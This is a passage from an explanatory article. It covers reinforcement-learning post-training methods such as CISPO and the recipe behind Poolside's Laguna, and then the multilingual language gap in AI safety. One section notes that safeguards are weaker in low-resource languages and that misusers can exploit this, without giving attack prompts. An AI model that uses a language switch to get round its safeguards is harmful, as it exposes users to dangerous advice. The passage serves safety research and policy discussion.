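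PPO's deficit is sometimes smaller. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a small test on Countdown, a number puzzle, in which a 3-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. Together, the comparisons support dropping the critic, since doing so saves memory and usually does not reduce quality, but they do not show that well-tuned PPO is bad.

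Dividing by the standard deviation also seems to matter little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar performance on mathematics problems whether they used GRPO's division, divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, or did not divide.

### The artisan and the model factory

In June 2026 Gallé spoke at Naver Labs Europe, his old laboratory, about how post-training had changed. According to his abstract, the recipe looks almost the same as in 2022, with some "mid-training" (a name he calls "arguably the worst misnomer in this process"), then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. But he wrote that "everything has changed" in how it is carried out. Teams now need carefully built environments for training models, language models that act as judges, and a well-chosen sequence of algorithms and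 rewards. He named two ways of managing this complexity, "the artisan and the model factory".

The abstract does not say which he prefers, but his employer, Poolside, describes its Model Factory as a way to make model building a repeatable industrial process "rather than artisanal projects". Every experiment is code in a single repository, the software records where each model and dataset came from, and researchers can move a successful idea into production by changing a setting. Poolside credits this system with getting Laguna XS.2 from the start of training to release in five weeks. But the company had just built the larger M.1, so some of the speed may have come from doing the same thing a second time.

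Laguna's post-training follows the sequence in Gallé's abstract. Mid-training used about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and coding examples. Fine-tuning made three passes over about 40 billion tokens, mostly records of agents writing software. Reinforcement learning came last. It used *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks the result, and no human preferences. For a coding task, the reward was 1 if Laguna's changes passed the repository's tests and 0 if they failed.

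This removes the reward model, and so the risk of over-optimising a flawed prediction of human preferences, but rewards still need careful design. Poolside added penalties of 0.1 for malformed output and for giving up too early, and a smaller penalty for the tokens that caused a tool to fail.

### CISPO and Laguna's recipe

Poolside calculates the advantage with a leave-one-out average, citing *Back to Basics*, but weights each of the other attempts by length. If one other attempt passed with 1,000 tokens and another failed with 3,000, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 a plain average would give. Poolside combined this with CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization) after testing CISPO against GRPO and another group-based method. Gallé is one of about a hundred contributors, listed alphabetically, so the choice was not his alone.

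MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, developed CISPO to fix a problem with clipping. It ran 16 rounds of updates on each batch, so the later rounds were well off-policy. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning, were rare at first. Their probability rose sharply after the first update, and clipping then excluded them from the remaining updates on that batch.

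CISPO keeps every token and limits only its weight. Let ρ be a token's probability now divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With a cap c, the token's contribution to the update is

min(ρ, c) × A × ∇ log π(token | context)

where A is the advantage of the whole answer. Suppose "Wait" had a probability of 1% when the model wrote a successful answer and has 3% now, so that ρ is 3. PPO with a limit of 1.2 would ignore the token. CISPO gives it a weight of 3, which corrects for how rarely the older model chose it. If the probability had risen to 8%, Laguna's cap of 5 would apply. Without the cap, the formula is REINFORCE with a correction for old data.

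In MiniMax's test on competition mathematics, CISPO matched DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, in half as many training steps. Khatri and colleagues, whose study used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, also found at first that CISPO reached a clearly higher level of performance than DAPO. In their finished recipe, DAPO reached about the same level as CISPO but less efficiently. Software details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In their early tests, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on the share of problems solved from 52% to 61%.

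### Why agents strain the 2024 argument

The 2024 experiments trained models on short answers, with two updates per batch. A coding agent like Laguna reads files, runs commands and waits for tests, and its record of a single task can fill 131,072 tokens. Some attempts finish long before others. If training waited for every attempt to finish, expensive processors would sit idle, so developers generate attempts and train the model at the same time. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) gives this idle time as the main reason for the move to off-policy methods. By the time an attempt ends, training may have updated the model several times.

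The ratios then spread out, and a few very large ones can dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that this makes both REINFORCE and GRPO much noisier when the data is old. Ahmadian and colleagues had discounted the problem of high variance because a pre-trained model starts strong, but a strong start does not prevent the variance that comes from old data. Leave-one-out averages also add a delay, because the algorithm cannot score any attempt until the whole group has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same wait in GRPO as a cause of stale data.

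Poolside dealt with much of this by using two to three times as many processors for generating attempts as for training, and by sending out new parameters every two updates. It allowed attempts to be up to 10 updates old, but none reached that limit. Laguna's training was therefore only moderately off-policy, and its wide clipping range affects only tokens whose probability has changed a lot.

Training on older data does not necessarily require PPO's full complexity either. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a simple off-policy method that matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while using fewer samples. The paper did not test the method on long agent tasks, where stale data is hardest to avoid.

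## What is the AI language gap, and why would it make models less safe?

Both preference datasets in *Back to Basics* are in English, which is typical of post-training. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and language models work well in only a few of them. Researchers at Cohere call this the *language gap*. It covers both capability, such as how well a model answers a medical question in Yoruba, and safety, meaning how reliably the model avoids hate speech, dangerous advice and other harmful output.

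Cohere's researchers published on the subject three times in a year. The first publication was *The AI Language Gap* (2024), a policy primer that the company's website credits to the "Cohere Labs team" (Cohere Labs is the newer name of Cohere For AI). *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) then focused on safety, and Gallé is not among its six authors. He is 14th of 16 authors on *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which is better read as the position of a group he belonged to than as a personal statement.

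### Why the gap exists, and why it grows

The most obvious cause is that data is spread unevenly across languages. English makes up 63% of website content, but only 16% of the world's people speak it, according to Radical Ventures' *Addressing the AI Language Gap*. A *low-resource language*, such as Swahili or Burmese, has little good digital text, however many people speak it. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* reports that about 1,500 languages have easily available data. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI. On either figure, at least 5,000 languages are still far from having good support.

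Computing power and researchers are just as concentrated. The UN panel reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. A university in a country without such clusters may have the speakers and linguists but no way to train a large model.

Newer training methods can widen the gap. Developers now use strong models to write training examples for other models and to score those models' answers. This saves a lot of human labour in languages that the strong model already handles well. In a language it handles badly, the examples contain mistakes and the scores favour the wrong answers. Models therefore improve faster in the well-served languages, and developers use the resulting models to produce the next round of data.

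Civil-society groups express the same worry about training on earlier models' output in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), but they offer no measurements. The evidence about AI judges is better. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test in which government bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The AI judges' verdicts differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

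### What tokenisation costs

Byte-pair encoding favours frequent sequences, so a vocabulary built mainly from English contains many whole English words but mostly fragments of words in rarer languages. Some scripts also need more bytes per character. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a Telugu character takes three, so the four-character Telugu word for water, నీరు, takes 12. A byte-based tokeniser with no Telugu merges would need 12 tokens for it, while "water" is often a single token. This is the worst case, since large vocabularies usually include some merges for other scripts.

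Companies generally charge by the token, so the same request costs more in a language that needs more tokens, and it takes longer to process. Researchers call this a "token tax" (Schlaepfer, 2026, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*). A long document also reaches the model's input limit sooner. Quality may suffer too. In a 2019 study of translation, Gallé found that longer token sequences were associated with worse results, although he was comparing compression algorithms, not languages.

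### Why safeguards weaken outside English

During post-training, a model learns what to refuse from examples that people have labelled by hand. Schlaepfer, a former Swiss diplomat, points out that labelled examples in low-resource languages are even harder to find than ordinary text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, concedes that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few well-resourced ones. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without learning to apply its safeguards in that language. The United Nations panel found that current models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English.

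Ordinary users bear much of the harm. Someone who writes in Swahili may receive dangerous advice that the same model would withhold from an English speaker. An English test would also miss local harms, such as a scam in a local language that exploits East African mobile-money services. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a health test translated from English may not include the questions that Indian patients ask about it.

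Anyone who wants to misuse a model can also exploit weak safeguards in one language. This is why Cohere Labs claims that the gap compromises the safety of all language models, including for people who use only English.

Schlaepfer reports that translating every request into English cannot fully close the performance gap. Translation can also carry over the wrong associations. In CEPA's *AI Has a Language Problem*, he mentions a multilingual model that linked the word "dove" with peace in every language, although the word can be an insult in Basque.

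It is still unclear which part of an AI product fails. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the weakness may be in the model, in the separate classifiers that companies use to screen requests and answers, or in both. The remedy depends on which part fails, because training a model in more languages would not fix a classifier that cannot process them.

### What Cohere's researchers measured

Standard tests can hide the gap. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* reports that 28% of the questions need culture-specific knowledge. Peppin and colleagues describe the same 28% more narrowly, as needing knowledge of Western culture, and add that 84.9% of the geography questions deal only with North America or Europe. A Telugu translation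 of MMLU therefore partly measures how much a model knows about the West. These figures show a bias in how developers measure capability, but they are not evidence about safety.

The Aya project is Cohere's main attempt to supply the missing data. It involved about 3,000 collaborators in 119 countries and produced 513 million training examples. That is about 170,000 per collaborator, so software must have generated or translated most of them.

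The project made the same compromise in its evaluation prompts. Aya has 250 human-written prompts for each of seven languages. To cover 101 languages, the team selected 200 prompts and translated them automatically. Peppin and colleagues defend this mixture because human writing is expensive and translations let researchers compare languages on identical questions. They also acknowledge that a translated harmful prompt can lose its harmful intent or become meaningless. A model tested on such prompts could look safer than it is.

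Cohere's researchers paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write prompts that test models for harmful output. The writers labelled the harm in each prompt as "global" if people in most places would recognise it, or "local" if it was tied to a particular culture or history. Another exercise suggests how much local knowledge matters. The Frontier Model Forum reports that more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages for a Singaporean government agency and elicited over 1,000 stereotypes.

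Cohere's researchers also tried to teach one model, Aya 101, to refuse harmful requests in all its languages. They used *safety context distillation*, in which a "teacher" model writes the examples:

1. The teacher model wrote refusals to harmful prompts that other researchers had already published.
2. The team translated this material automatically into 101 languages.
3. It then fine-tuned Aya 101 on the prompts and their safe responses.

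Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. The percentages don't show how many answers were harmful to begin with, but if 80 of every 100 were, between 9 and 18 would still be harmful afterwards. Peppin and colleagues also report that the general quality of the model's answers fell. The 2025 paper repeats the reduction in harm but leaves out the drop in quality.

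Later work avoided the trade-off, at least by Cohere's own measurements. Training on the native speakers' prompts, either by imitation or with DPO, significantly reduced harmful output while maintaining general performance. Training on local harms also made models better at avoiding global ones. This is the best evidence for the idea that safety work in more languages helps everyone, but it is limited because six of the eight languages are among the most widely spoken in the world.

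### When people disagree about what is safe

The people who label data disagree, so collecting labels in more languages does not settle what a model should do. In a 2024 workshop paper, *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant examined datasets in which people from different demographic groups had labelled the same material for safety. Of the seven papers that ML Anthology lists for Gallé, it is the only one mainly about safety.

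Developers usually combine such labels into one, often by majority vote. Suppose seven out of ten people judge an answer safe, and the three who call it unsafe all belong to the same minority. The majority vote is "safe", and a model trained on that label learns nothing about the objection. Labeling the answer "unsafe" instead would override the other seven.

Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety labels contradict one another and that existing methods of combining them do not remove the contradiction. The labels also varied between people with different combinations of characteristics, and combining the labels erased these differences. For instance, young women might disagree with the majority even if women as a whole and young people as a whole did not.

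They also borrowed measures from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In the example above, the majority label agrees with 70% of all annotators but with none of the minority. The label looks acceptable on a measure based on the average, but very bad on one based on the worst-off group. Yang and colleagues concluded that such measures can help show how much a method of combining labels disadvantages minorities. The measures do not determine how much weight each group should get.

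*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which most demographic groups judged some material unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. The paper proposes modelling each group's judgements as rules and adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. The added rules can only make the result stricter, so they would help groups whose objections the majority overlooks, but not a group that finds the majority too cautious.

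The same difficulty affects RLHF, where the reward model's single score hides disagreement between the people who compared answers. BigScience could leave its values unranked, but a developer who needs one label per answer has to choose whose judgment to follow when people disagree.

### What should governments do?

The recommendations in Cohere's three texts overlap heavily.

| | Cohere Labs, June 2024 | Peppin and colleagues, December 2024 | *The Multilingual Divide*, May 2025 |
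|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Support multilingual datasets | Use annotators from different languages and cultures | Support multilingual datasets |
| Research | Direct resources to multilingual research and development | Work on multilingual safety throughout training | Support multilingual research |
| Transparency | Share knowledge among researchers, developers and communities | Report which languages a model covers | Support transparency |
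| Safety | Recognise that multilingual work makes all models safer | Include more languages, to the benefit of all | The subject of the whole paper |

The primer treats safety as one of three consequences of the gap, alongside exclusion and cultural bias. The main change in the 2025 paper is that safety becomes the primary argument for closing the gap. This argument may persuade governments that would not spend money on linguistic fairness, but it also makes the case depend more on evidence from a small number of languages.

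None of these recommendations specifies which languages should come first. Schlaepfer supports closing the gap but thinks it "hardly practical" simply to call for more investment in thousands of languages. He wants governments to pool their needs across borders and agree on criteria for investment, such as how many people would benefit. That criterion would favour Swahili over a language with 5,000 speakers, so many of the worst-served communities would have to wait.

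The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into tiers instead. High-priority languages would get full evaluations, others basic ones, and low-resource languages a minimum level of safety and some targeted research. This is more realistic than equal coverage, but its value for low-resource languages depends on how high developers set the minimum.

Cohere also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells multilingual models. Radical Ventures, a Cohere investor, promoted the primer in the same newsletter that announced Cohere's $5.5 billion valuation. This interest is a better reason to be cautious about the remedies than to doubt the diagnosis. The UN panel reached a similar diagnosis, but Cohere's researchers produced most of the evidence that Aya's methods work. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that companies also consider smaller models for groups of related languages,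 rather than fitting many languages into one model as Aya 101 does.

### What industry and the UN had done by 2026

In February 2026, AI developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India. One of the two commitments concerns testing AI in more languages and cultures. Companies and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise together, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary.

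Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the promise but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. They want the evaluators to be independent of the companies and the results to be published regularly. In July, the Frontier Model Forum reported that most multilingual safety benchmarks covered only 10 to 20 languages.

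Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Schlaepfer had urged delegates to treat multilingual AI as a matter of national interest and to press for language-specific checks on models before companies release them. The co-chairs reported agreement in four areas: AI's promise and wider effects, unequal capacity, human rights, and international cooperation. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines these areas, and the outline mentions language only in a list of AI's implications.

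According to the Global Network Initiative, civil-society groups made a more specific request, calling on governments to treat data about poorly documented populations, collected with consent, as a "time-critical priority". Governments can take this up at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
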